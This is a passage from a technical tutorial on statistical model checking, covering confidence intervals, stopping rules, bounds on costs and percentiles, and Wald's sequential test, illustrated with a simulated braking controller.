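The Wilson interval fixes this defect. It keeps every p that is within z standard errors of p̂, and computes the standard error from p instead of p̂. With no violations in 50 runs, it gives a sensible interval of 0 to 0.051. But a single violation raises the lower end to 0.00447. If the true p is 0.0044, the interval therefore contains it only when no run fails, which has probability 0.9956⁵⁰, or 80%.

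| Method (95%, two-sided) | Interval for 12 collisions in 1,000 runs | Sound for every p? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.0549 | yes |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0062 to 0.0209 | yes |
| Wald | 0.0053 to 0.0187 | no |
| Wilson | 0.0069 to 0.0209 | no |

Wilson's interval reaches the stated level of coverage on average over all values of p between 0 and 1. That average is of little use for testing safety-critical systems, whose failure probabilities cluster at one end of the range. Hoeffding's interval has the opposite fault. In the same calculation, its coverage was above 98% throughout, when the target was 90%, which is safe but requires more runs than necessary.

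A continuity correction widens Wilson's interval slightly and brings it much closer to being sound. Meggendorfer and two colleagues listed the corrected interval as sound in 2024, but all three later joined Budde and Hartmanns in classifying it as unsound, because its coverage can drop below the stated level when that level is high and p is close to 0 or 1.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing whether AI agents have become worse after a change, proves a limit on false passes using the Clopper-Pearson interval, but notes that its software uses the Wilson interval, which has similar coverage. Similar coverage may be good enough for many purposes, but the theorem does not apply to the verdicts that users receive.

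### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

The advance calculation required 9,701 runs for a half-width of 0.01, yet the braking controller's interval had a half-width of 0.0073 after only 1,000. In 1965, Chow and Robbins studied a rule that skips this calculation, recomputes the Wald interval after every run, and stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. They proved that the rule's coverage approaches the stated level as ε shrinks towards zero, but their proof does not guarantee its coverage at any particular ε.

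The stopping rule remains unsound when the Clopper-Pearson interval replaces the Wald interval. *Confidence Intervals*, a page in the documentation of UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems, describes this combination as the tool's method when the user does not set the number of runs. At ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the tool needs about 411 runs when p is near one half and can stop after 72 when p is very small, while Hoeffding's bound requires 738. But the Clopper-Pearson guarantee assumes that n does not depend on the results, and this rule uses the results to decide when to stop. The interval narrows fastest when few runs fail, so the rule tends to stop early on batches that happen to contain too few failures.

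A small example shows the effect. Suppose the engineer wants a half-width of 0.05 at 90% confidence.

- If the first 29 runs are all clean, the interval is 0 to 0.098, and she stops.
- If exactly one of those 29 runs fails and the next 16 are clean, she stops at run 45 with an interval of 0.0011 to 0.1011.

Suppose the true p is 0.1012, just above both intervals. The probability that she stops at run 29 with no failures is 0.8988²⁹ = 0.045, and the probability that she stops at run 45 with one failure is 29 × 0.1012 × 0.8988⁴⁴ = 0.027. The upper end of her interval is therefore too low 7.2% of the time, whereas a fixed n would have limited this error to 5%. Intervals that lie entirely above p add to the errors. Budde and colleagues calculated the rule's coverage, counting both kinds of error, for the same precision and confidence level and found that it was below 90% for some values of p.

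Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that an ordinary interval, if recomputed forever as runs accumulate, will with probability one exclude the true p at some point. The interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the random error of p̂ keeps returning to a level that shrinks slightly more slowly. Someone who could wait for the right moment to stop could therefore make the interval wrong every time. Stopping at a given width leaves less choice about when to stop, so the errors are milder. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which existing programs that use Hoeffding's bound fail reliably, because the bound is so conservative. They nevertheless list six published methods whose proofs of correctness overlook the problem, all for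 systems in which some choices have no assigned probabilities.

The difficulty does not arise when Hoeffding's bound is used to estimate a single probability. The bound's ε depends only on n and δ, so sampling until the interval reaches a chosen width is the same as fixing n in advance.

### Sound ways to save runs

Stopping early is legitimate if someone has proved that the stopping rule preserves the guarantee, as *Adaptive Stopping Algorithms Based on Concentration Inequalities* emphasises. It is still safest to compute n for the worst case and complete every run. At ε = 0.05 and 90% confidence, this takes 290 runs with the Clopper-Pearson interval. Budde and colleagues recommend this fixed design over Chen's method, the only fully sequential method that held up in their calculations. Chen's method has no complete proof and needs more runs than the fixed design for many values of p.

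A two-step scheme does better when p is small. The engineer spends part of δ on a rough interval for p, then uses the least favourable value in that interval to calculate how many more runs to do. This calls for a formula that rewards a small p. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017), in *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*, recommend an inequality by Massart, which for p below one half gives

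n = 2(p + ε/3)(1 − p − ε/3) · ln(2/δ) / ε².

At p = 0.5 this is almost the same as Hoeffding's formula. At p = 0.05, with ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, it comes to 3,725 runs instead of 18,445. (Jegourel and colleagues print 3,283, which is the number that the inequality requires for underestimates alone.)

Suppose the engineer wants to know the braking controller's p to within 0.005, and had planned the 1,000 runs as the first step. Of the permitted 5% chance of error, she allots 1 percentage point to this step. The 99% Clopper-Pearson interval for 12 collisions is 0.005 to 0.024. Putting p = 0.024 and the remaining δ = 0.04 into Massart's formula gives 7,827 fresh runs, for a total of about 8,800. A fixed design for the worst case would have taken about 38,600. The Clopper-Pearson interval misses p at most 1% of the time, and when it contains p, the second estimate is off by more than 0.005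 at most 4% of the time, so the total chance of error is at most 5%.

Frey proposed keeping the simple stopping rule but using a stricter confidence level at each check, calculated beforehand so that the overall coverage meets its target. According to Budde and colleagues, that calculation becomes very hard at sample sizes of only 100 to 1,000.

Confidence sequences, which Kueffner and colleagues use, let the engineer check the results as often as they like. A confidence sequence gives an interval for each n, and the probability that all of these intervals contain p is at least 1 − δ. In one of their constructions, L(u) = uᵏ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of the observed series of verdicts, after k failures in n runs, if the failure probability were u. For each candidate value q, the engineer divides the average of L(u) over all u between 0 and 1 by L(q). If q is the true value, this ratio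 has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, by Ville's inequality. The engineer can therefore discard any q whose ratio exceeds 20.

After 12 collisions in 1,000 runs, the remaining values range from 0.0030 to 0.0309. This interval is nearly twice as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval, and it does not show whether the braking requirement is met. In exchange, the engineer may check the result after every run and stop or continue for any reason.

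### When no run fails

If a system is good enough, the engineer may see no failures at all. The upper bound then takes a simple form. A system with failure probability p produces n clean runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives the one-sided bound

p_U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If a system completes 1,000 runs without a failure, then at 95% confidence its failure probability p is at most 0.0030. For n runs without a failure, the bound is close to 3/n because ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

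The two-sided version puts δ/2 in place of δ. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. At one setting of the model's randomness they observed no harmful answers, so the lower bound was zero, and sampling alone could not tell them whether the model was capable of one. If the engineer cares only about the upper bound, the two-sided version wastes runs. To show that p is at most 0.0001, it needs 36,887 clean runs, while the one-sided version needs

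ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999) = 29,955.8,

or 29,956. At one second per run, that is a little over eight hours.

The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the failure probability p. For each value of p, the table gives the number of runs without a failure needed to show with 95% confidence that p is at most that value, and the approximate number of runs needed to estimate a p of that size to within 10% of its value.

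| p | Clean runs to show that p is no higher | Runs to estimate p to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 149 | 19,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 380,000 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 3.8 million |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 380 million |

The last entry would take twelve years at one run per second. This growth does not appear when the absolute precision is fixed. An ε of 0.01 requires at most 9,701 runs for any p, but an estimate of "0.0001, give or take 0.01" does not distinguish a very safe controller from one that fails half a per cent of the time.

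The middle column also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that no run fails. If the true p is 0.00005, half the permitted value, there is only a 22% chance that all 29,956 runs succeed. To have a 90% chance of passing, a controller needs a failure probability of about 1/28 of the permitted value.

A single failure in those 29,956 runs raises the upper bound from 0.0001 to about 0.00016. An engineer who had planned to tolerate one failure would have needed about 47,400 runs. One who plans for none, sees one, and then extends the test to 47,400 runs is again letting the results determine n. If p is just above 0.0001, the system has a 5% chance of passing at the first attempt and a 2.6% chance of passing after the extension, so the real risk of a false pass is 7.6%.

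Importance sampling and splitting can make it practical to estimate very small probabilities. Importance sampling makes failures artificially common and weights the runs to correct for this. Splitting restarts many copies of any run that comes close to failing.

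## Estimating expected costs and percentiles

Many questions about a system have numerical rather than yes-or-no answers, such as how much energy the car uses or how far it travels before it stops. For these questions, the monitor returns one number per run, here called the run's cost. The cost can also be the robustness value of a temporal logic formula, as in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022). Many papers use the term "reward" instead, and call the mean over all possible runs the "expected reward".

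### Why a mean is harder to bound than a probability

Each violation adds exactly one to the count, however bad it was, but a cost can be arbitrarily large, so one very rare run can contribute as much to the mean as all the others together. Budde and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a tiny Markov chain in which a run costs 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and nothing otherwise, so the mean cost is 1. They drew 500 runs and computed the textbook 95% interval, the observed mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many repetitions, this interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time.

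The reason is that 500 runs usually miss the expensive state. All 500 have zero cost with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 0. The Wald interval for a probability has the same defect when no run fails, and the Clopper-Pearson interval fixes it. For costs, no method can fix it from the runs alone. Whatever finite upper bound a method returns for 500 zeros, the true mean exceeds it if the expensive state's cost is high enough, and about 61% of batches will still consist of zeros.

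The chain is an extreme case. Budde and colleagues also tested the textbook interval on 44 cases from a public collection of verification models. For each case, they computed 5,000 intervals, each from 1,000 runs. Coverage was significantly below 95% in ten cases, but never lower than 90.8%. When they instead sampled until the interval was narrow enough, coverage was significantly below 95% in 16 cases and fell as low as 72.3%.

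A sound upper bound on the mean therefore needs a maximum cost established independently of the runs. If no state costs more than r and a run has at most c steps, no run can cost more than (c + 1)r. Where no natural maximum exists, *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) suggests cutting off costs at a chosen ceiling. The bound then applies to the mean of the cut-off costs, which may be lower than the mean of the original costs.

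### A band around the whole distribution

If the cost always lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval for its mean with half-width (b − a)ε, where ε is the half-width for a probability at the same sample size and confidence level. Budde and colleagues instead recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which statistical model checkers had not used before.

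Let F(x) be the probability that a run costs at most x, and let F̂(x) be the share of the n observed runs that cost at most x. For a single x fixed in advance, F(x) is an ordinary probability, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of F̂(x). The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality puts the same limit on the largest error over all x at once:

Pr(supₓ |F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz published their inequality in 1956 without the exact constant, and Massart showed in 1990 that the factor 2 suffices. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky--Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Massart inequality* (2024) tracks a quantity with average 1 as x decreases and bounds how large it ever gets, much as Ville's inequality does for confidence sequences.

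For 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, ε is therefore 0.043, the same as for the failure probability. With that confidence, the true F is within 0.043 of the observed F̂ at every point, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The two most extreme distributions that fit inside the band give an interval for the mean. Its lower end is the average cost after the largest costs, a fraction ε of the runs, are replaced with the minimum a. Its upper end is the average cost after the smallest costs, also a fraction ε, are replaced with the maximum b.

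Suppose the braking engineer records the stopping distance in each of the 1,000 runs. In the 12 collisions, the simulated car continues through the obstacle until it stops. The track is 100 metres long, so a = 0 and b = 100. The distances average 30 metres. The 43 longest average 40 metres, and replacing them with 0 lowers the mean by 0.043 × 40, to 28.3. The 43 shortest average 22 metres, and replacing them with 100 raises the mean by 0.043 × 78, to 33.4. Hoeffding's interval is wider, from 25.7 to 34.3.

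The interval from the band is never wider than Hoeffding's. Each replacement affects a share ε of the runs and changes each of them by at most b − a, so it shifts the mean by at most ε(b − a), which is Hoeffding's margin. The two intervals coincide if at least a share ε of the runs lies at each extreme. This is usually the case for yes-or-no outcomes, where Clopper-Pearson is the better choice. The band's interval is narrowest relative to Hoeffding's when all runs cost the same, and is then half as wide. On the 44 benchmark cases, with 500,000 runs each, Hoeffding's intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide as the band's.

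Both methods work poorly when the maximum possible cost is far above the costs that occur. In one model of a wireless network, the true mean cost was 13,469, but the theoretical maximum was in the tens of millions. With 1,000 runs, the band gave an interval half-width of about 656,000. The textbook interval had a half-width of 184, but this was one of the ten cases in which its coverage fell short.

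### Costs with no maximum

Some costs have no maximum. If a device retries until it succeeds, and each attempt costs 1 and succeeds half the time, the mean cost is 2 but the total can be any positive whole number. In theory, the engineer can still bound the mean cost of a finite Markov chain, given limits on its number of states, its transition probabilities and its cost per state. These limits determine a run length beyond which the remaining expected cost is negligible. But Budde and colleagues' formula gives a length of more than 500 million steps for a chain with only five states, a smallest transition probability of 0.05, a cost of at most 1 per state and a tolerance of 1.

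In practice, they propose giving up the upper bound and keeping the lower one, which requires only that costs cannot be negative. The engineer replaces the largest share ε of the costs with zero and averages. For any number of runs n, this average is at most the true mean with the stated confidence. It also approaches the true mean as n grows, if that mean is finite, because costs above a high enough level t then contribute negligibly to the mean. Below t, the band causes an error of at most 2tε, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

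One benchmark model counts how many draws of four coupons a collector needs to complete a set of 15. The true mean is 12.82. The lower bound averaged 9.9 after 100 runs, 11.8 after 1,000 and 12.8 after a million. Across all 44 cases, ten times as many runs cut the distance to the true mean by a factor of 2.6 on average. Convergence is slower when high-cost runs are rare. In a variant of the wireless model with a true mean of 35,914, the bound was 12,983 after 1,000 runs and 34,519 after a million. An engineer cannot tell from the output whether the bound is converging quickly or slowly.

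A lower bound is useful for a reward, such as the number of messages delivered. For a cost, it can show that a system exceeds its budget but not that it stays within budget, which requires an upper bound.

### Percentiles and the worst share of outcomes

Safety requirements often concern bad runs more than average ones. The 95th percentile of the stopping distance is the smallest distance within which the car stops in at least 95% of runs. Conditional value-at-risk is the mean of the worst outcomes, here the longest 5% of stopping distances. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) obtains both from the same band.

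The band also bounds percentiles. The true F may be up to 0.043 above or below F̂, so the 95th percentile lies between the empirical 90.7th and 99.3rd percentiles. These are the 908th and 993rd shortest of the 1,000 distances, or 35.2 and 44.0 metres in this example. The band gives no upper bound on the 99th percentile, because that bound would be the empirical 103.3rd percentile, which does not exist. An upper bound requires ε to be at most 0.01, which takes 18,445 runs.

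| Quantity (metres) | Observed | 95% bounds, no known maximum | 95% bounds, maximum of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30.0 | at least 28.3 | 28.3 to 33.4 |
| 95th percentile | 36.6 | 35.2 to 44.0 | 35.2 to 44.0 |
| 99th percentile | 43.0 | at least 36.5 | 36.5 to 100 |
| Mean of the longest 5% | 39.5 | at least 36.0 | 36.0 to 92.5 |

The last upper bound is so high because the band allows 4.3% of all runs to reach the maximum, and those make up most of the worst 5%. The other 0.7% are the seven longest distances in the data, which average 47 metres. The bound is therefore (4.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 47)/5, or about 92.5. With 100,000 runs and the same pattern of distances, it would fall to about 45. In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) found their upper bound significantly tighter than an earlier one by Brown in most cases. Every method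 still needs some limit on the largest costs.

The 2025 paper obtains upper bounds on conditional value-at-risk without a maximum because it averages the lowest share of outcomes, which excludes rare, enormous values. That share is the worst only when the numbers are rewards, so the result does not contradict the previous point.

Its experiments used the 30th percentile and the mean of the lowest 30%. On the coupon model, which has 17 billion states, 1,000 runs gave a 30th percentile of 10 draws, with an interval from 10 to 11. The mean of the lowest 30% was 8.71, with an interval from 7.28 to 9.21. For the ordinary mean, the tool could give only a lower bound of 11.82. On a model of an embedded control system, the tool found no lower limit for the cost and gave no interval for either mean. It still bounded the 30th percentile between 0.15 and 0.19, because estimating a percentile doesn't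 require limits on the cost.

More runs do not always narrow a percentile's interval to a point. If a cost is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the median is 1. But any underestimate of F(1) moves the estimated median to 2, so the interval's upper bound stays at 2 however many runs the engineer adds.

The band covers all of F at once, so a single 95% guarantee applies to every row of the table together, and the engineer can choose which percentile to report after seeing the data. She cannot keep sampling until an interval looks narrow enough and still keep the guarantee, for the same reason as with probabilities. To allow repeated checks, Budde and colleagues divide δ among the planned checks, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on, while the total number of runs grows with the square of the check's number. At 95% confidence, the band would extend 0.047 above and below the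 estimate of F after 1,000 runs, 0.025 after 4,000 and 0.018 after 9,000.

### Bounding a single percentile with order statistics

Bounding a single percentile, chosen in advance, takes far fewer runs than the band. The largest of n runs falls below the 99th percentile only if every run does, which has probability at most 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 299, so the largest of 299 runs is at least the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. For the 95th percentile, 59 runs are enough. The one-sided version of the band needs 14,979 runs to give any upper bound on the 99th percentile.

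The method goes back to Wilks in 1941. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) reports that the German nuclear safety institute GRS brought it into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. A method that works with 59 runs is attractive in that field because reactor simulations are slow.

With more runs, the engineer can take the bound from a less extreme run. The number of runs above the 99th percentile follows a binomial distribution, or is bounded by a binomial distribution if costs can tie. Among 1,000 runs, four or fewer lie above it with probability 2.9%, and five or fewer with probability 6.6%. The fifth-longest distance, 45.6 metres, is therefore a valid 95% upper bound. Its actual confidence is 97.1%, because ranks are whole numbers and the sixth-longest distance would give only 93.4%. *Calibrated Bayesian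 Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) counts this conservatism as a major limitation of the method. For the 95th percentile, a two-sided interval runs from the 936th to the 964th shortest distance, which spans about a third as many ranks as the band's interval from the 908th to the 993rd.

Using the largest run as the estimate requires fewer runs but tends to overshoot. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the rule on a normal distribution, where the true 99th percentile is 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. The largest of 299 runs averaged 2.874, or 24% too high. The fifth-largest of 913 runs has the same guarantee and was 11% too high.

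Vincent and colleagues compared such bounds on simulated robots, using 100 runs for each bound. Their bounds on percentiles and failure probabilities were quite tight, while those on the mean and on conditional value-at-risk, which they derived from the band, were somewhat loose. They also point out that limiting a percentile is equivalent to limiting a failure probability. For example, requiring the 99th percentile of the stopping distance to be at most 50 metres is the same as requiring that at most 1% of runs exceed 50 metres. In 1,000 runs, the fifth-longest distance is within 50 metres exactly when at most four runs exceed 50 metres, and four is also the largest number of violations for which the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound stays below 1%.

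## Testing a threshold with the sequential probability ratio test

The braking requirement is only that p be at most 0.02, and an engineer can often check that with far fewer runs than a precise estimate of p would take. If most runs ended in a crash, a handful would be enough to conclude that p is above 0.02. The number of runs needed grows without limit as p approaches 0.02.

### The indifference region

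Suppose the engineer wants a test that accepts at least 95% of the time if p is at most 0.02, and at most 5% of the time if p is any higher. No test with a fixed number of runs can do this. The probability of acceptance is a sum of binomial terms, so it changes smoothly with p. A test that accepts 95% of the time at p = 0.02 also accepts about 95% of the time at p = 0.020001, where it should accept at most 5% of the time.

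The way out is to give up the guarantee for values of p near the threshold. The engineer chooses two endpoints, here 0.01 and 0.03. If p is 0.01 or less, the test may reject with probability at most alpha. If p is 0.03 or more, it may accept with probability at most beta. Between the endpoints is the indifference region, where either verdict counts as acceptable. With alpha and beta both 5%, the approximate number of runs for a fixed-size test depends on the region as follows:

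| Indifference region | Runs |
|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 494 |
| 0.019 to 0.021 | 53,000 |
| 0.0199 to 0.0201 | 5.3 million |

A region one tenth as wide needs about a hundred times as many runs.

The engineer only has to check the error probabilities at the two endpoints because, as Wang and colleagues note, these are the hardest cases to tell apart. A higher p can only add collisions, and an extra collision never helps a controller pass the tests below, so a controller with p = 0.05 is less likely to pass than one with p = 0.03.

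### The fixed-size test

The simplest test fixes two numbers in advance, the number of runs n and a cut-off c, and accepts if at most c runs fail. Legay and colleagues call this a single sampling plan. There is usually no exact formula for the smallest n, so Younes finds it approximately with a binary search. A bell-curve approximation gives a starting point. If p₀ and p₁ are the lower and upper endpoints, and alpha and beta are equal, then

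n ≈ (z · (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²,

where z is 1.645 for error probabilities of 5%. For the braking controller this comes to 494.

The exact binomial probabilities are slightly less favourable. With 494 runs and a cut-off of 8, the test rejects a controller with p = 0.01 about 6.3% of the time. With a cut-off of 9, it accepts a controller with p = 0.03 about 7.3% of the time. The smallest plan that keeps both error rates within 5% has 521 runs and a cut-off of 9.

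The engineer can sometimes stop before finishing all 521 runs. She can reject the controller at the tenth collision or accept it after 512 safe runs, because later runs cannot change either result. Accepting a good controller still takes almost all the runs.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald devised a test during the Second World War that stops as soon as the runs favour one endpoint strongly enough, and published it as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Younes and Simmons brought it into statistical model checking in 2002. It measures the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed runs if p were 0.03, divided by their probability if p were 0.01. After n runs with k collisions the ratio is

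Λ = (0.03/0.01)ᵏ · (0.97/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Each collision triples Λ, and each safe run reduces it by about 2%. The logarithm of Λ is easier to work with and starts at zero. A collision adds ln 3 = 1.099 and a safe run subtracts 0.0204, so one collision cancels about 54 safe runs.

The test rejects the controller when Λ reaches an upper boundary A and accepts it when Λ falls to a lower boundary B. Wald's usual choice is

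A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

With both errors at 5%, A is 19 and B is 1/19, so the logarithm must reach plus or minus 2.944. (Legay and colleagues' 2010 overview prints the two verdicts the wrong way round.)

If no run fails, the test accepts after 145 runs, because 2.944/0.0204 is just over 144. It can reject after as few as three runs, if all three are collisions, and it rejects whenever three collisions occur in the first 20. Suppose instead that the 12 collisions in the engineer's 1,000 runs had come at regular intervals, one every 83 runs. After three collisions and 306 safe runs, the logarithm would have been

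3 × 1.0986 − 306 × 0.02041 = −2.949,

and the test would have accepted at run 309.

To see why the boundaries limit the errors, consider all the sequences of runs that end in acceptance. For each of them Λ is at most B, so the sequence is at most B times as probable under p = 0.03 as under p = 0.01. Adding up all these sequences gives

Pr(accept if p = 0.03) ≤ B · Pr(accept if p = 0.01) ≤ B.

The same argument for the sequences that end in rejection gives

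Pr(reject if p = 0.01) ≤ Pr(reject if p = 0.03)/A ≤ 1/A.

The argument does not use n, so the engineer may check Λ after every run. Repeated checking invalidates the guarantee of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which assumes a fixed n.

The average number of runs follows from the average change per run. If p = 0.01, the logarithm changes on average by

0.01 × 1.0986 − 0.99 × 0.0204 = −0.00922

per run. It ends near −2.944 in 95% of tests and near +2.944 in the other 5%, or at −2.65 on average. The test therefore takes about 2.65/0.00922 = 287 runs. At p = 0.03 the average change is +0.01316, and the test takes about 201 runs. Both figures are well below the 521 of the fixed-size test. They are slightly too low, because they assume that the logarithm stops exactly on a boundary, whereas a collision usually carries it some way past.

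Running the test on several machines can bias the result. If runs with a collision tend to finish sooner than runs in which the car stops safely, the first results to arrive contain too many collisions. An engineer can avoid this bias by counting runs in the order they started. In *Checking & Distributing Statistical Model Checking*, Bulychev, David and colleagues present an algorithm that distributes the test without bias, and implement it in UPPAAL.

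### How well the usual boundaries keep their promise

With A = 19 and B = 1/19, the argument above limits each error probability to 1/19, or 5.26%, slightly more than the 5% the engineer asked for. A slightly finer version of the argument shows that the two error probabilities add up to at most alpha plus beta, so at most one of them can exceed its target. Legay and colleagues repeat an example of Younes's with targets of 20% and 10%. The guaranteed limits were 22.2% and 12.5%, but the observed error rates in 10,000 simulated tests were 17.5% and 8.2%.

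The error probabilities are usually lower because Λ overshoots the boundary, so the final evidence is stronger than the test required. In the braking example, each safe run lowers Λ by only 2%, so it hardly overshoots the lower boundary, while a collision can push it far past the upper one. As a result, the probability of rejecting a controller with p = 0.01 is only about 3%, but the probability of accepting one with p = 0.03, which is the more dangerous error for a safety requirement, is almost exactly 5%, leaving no margin.

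Budde and colleagues classify Wald's test as sound if it is allowed to give wrong answers inside the indifference region. That holds for suitable boundaries, but Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that the usual approximate boundaries do not guarantee error rates of at most α and β. They change the test statistic so that it does not overshoot. A cruder remedy is to set A = 1/α and B = β, here 20 and 1/20. This guarantees that both error rates are at most 5%, and a controller with no collisions then needs 147 runs instead of 145.

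### Between the endpoints

Wald's approximation also gives the probability of acceptance for values of p inside the region. For a given p, let h be the non-zero number that solves

p · 3ʰ + (1 − p) · (0.97/0.99)ʰ = 1.

The left-hand side is the average factor by which one run multiplies Λʰ, so Λʰ stays at 1 on average throughout the test. At the end Λʰ is about 19⁻ʰ if the test accepts and 19ʰ if it rejects. Only one probability of acceptance makes the average of these two values equal to 1:

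Pr(accept) ≈ 19ʰ / (1 + 19ʰ).

The solution is h = 1 at p = 0.01, which gives 95%, and h = −1 at p = 0.03, which gives 5%. The curve falls steadily between these two points.

| True p | Probability of acceptance | Average runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99.7% | 198 |
| 0.010 | 95% | 287 |
| 0.015 | 73% | 380 |
| 0.018 | 52% | 388 |
| 0.020 | 38% | 367 |
| 0.022 | 26% | 334 |
| 0.025 | 14% | 278 |
| 0.030 | 5% | 201 |

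A controller with p = 0.022 violates the requirement but passes about a quarter of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee, which for this region covers only controllers with p of at least 0.03. An acceptance therefore does not establish that p is below 0.02.

If 0.02 is a hard limit, the engineer should make it the upper endpoint of the indifference region. With a region from 0.01 to 0.02, a collision adds 0.693 to the logarithm and a safe run subtracts 0.0102. The test accepts after 291 runs if there are no collisions. On average, it takes about 850 runs to reach a decision at p = 0.01 and 680 at p = 0.02. Twelve evenly spaced collisions in 1,000 runs would leave the logarithm at −1.71, short of the acceptance boundary. If collisions continued at the same rate, the test would accept after about 1,700 runs in total.

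The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound from the same 1,000 runs was 0.0194, which was enough to accept. This bound can support a stronger conclusion from the same data because the engineer looks at the results only once.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test whose two error probabilities are no higher than those of Wald's test needs at least as many runs on average at both endpoints, p = 0.01 and p = 0.03. The theorem doesn't cover other values of p.

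Inside the indifference region, Wald's test can need more runs than a fixed-size test. With 5% error rates, its average peaks at about 390 runs, still below the fixed-size test's 521. But if alpha and beta are both 0.1%, it averages about 2,130 runs near p = 0.018, while the fixed-size test needs about 1,740. An individual test can also take much longer than the average. By a rough calculation, more than a fifth of the tests with 5% error rates need more than 521 runs at p = 0.018, and no number of runs guarantees that a test will finish.

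In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits*, Xinjia Chen (2010) notes that the sequential probability ratio test is efficient at only some values of p and has no maximum number of runs. His alternative computes Clopper-Pearson limits after each run and stops when the upper limit falls to the upper endpoint of the region or the lower limit rises to the lower endpoint. To allow for the repeated checking, Chen makes the limits stricter until the whole procedure's error probabilities are low enough at both endpoints. The limits eventually become narrow enough to trigger a stop, so the number of runs has a maximum, which the engineer can calculate beforehand.

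### Allowing the test to answer "undecided"

When p lies inside the region, a wrong verdict may be unacceptable even if a delayed one is acceptable. In *Error control for probabilistic model checking* (2006), Younes presents a test that limits the probability of error for every p by allowing "undecided" as a result. It applies two of Wald's tests to the same sequence of runs. For the braking controller, one would use the region from 0.01 to 0.02 and the other would use 0.02 to 0.03. The engineer continues until both tests have reached a verdict, and reports "undecided" if the verdicts differ.

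If p is above 0.02, a wrong acceptance requires the 0.01-to-0.02 test to accept, which has probability at most beta. If p is at most 0.02, a wrong rejection requires the 0.02-to-0.03 test to reject, which has probability at most alpha. These limits therefore cover every value of p, but each region is half as wide as before, so the procedure needs more runs. It averages at least 850 runs instead of 287 at p = 0.01, and at least 1,200 instead of 201 at p = 0.03.

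Any sound confidence interval can also serve as a test of this kind, as Budde and colleagues explain. The answer is yes if the whole interval is below the threshold, no if it is above, and unknown otherwise. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for the 1,000 braking runs gives "unknown".

*On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) sorts the available tests by what goes wrong when p is very close to the threshold. Wald's test and the fixed-size test with an indifference region give too many wrong verdicts. Tests based on confidence intervals of a chosen size often give no verdict. A third group always gives a verdict and stays within its error limit, but can need a very large number of runs.

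They repeated each test 1,000 times on simulated coin flips, with error limits of 5%. In the hardest case, the threshold was 0.5 and the true probability was 0.501. The "assumed distance" in the table is how far the user assumes the true probability lies from the threshold. For Wald's test and the fixed-size test, it is half the width of the indifference region.

| Test | Assumed distance | Right | Wrong | No verdict | Average runs |
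|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.1 | 48% | 52% | 0% | 68 |
| Wald | 0.001 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 312,000 |
| Fixed size | 0.001 | 96% | 4% | 0% | 676,000 |
| Fixed-size interval | 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 90% | 259 |
| Fixed-size interval | 0.001 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 2.6 million |
| Darling-Robbins | 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 27 million |
| Darling-Robbins | 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 22 million |

With an indifference region a hundred times too wide, Wald's test did no better than guessing, and nothing in its output would have warned the user. The interval test had equally little evidence but mostly withheld its verdict. (The 6% in the second row is within sampling error of the 5% limit.)

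A region that is too narrow adds far fewer runs to Wald's test than to a fixed-size test. When the true probability was 0.6 and the assumed distance was 0.001, Wald's test stopped after 3,670 runs on average, while the fixed-size test took the same 676,000 as before. An engineer who uses Wald's test and doesn't know how close p is to the threshold can therefore reasonably choose a narrow region.

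### Tests without an indifference region

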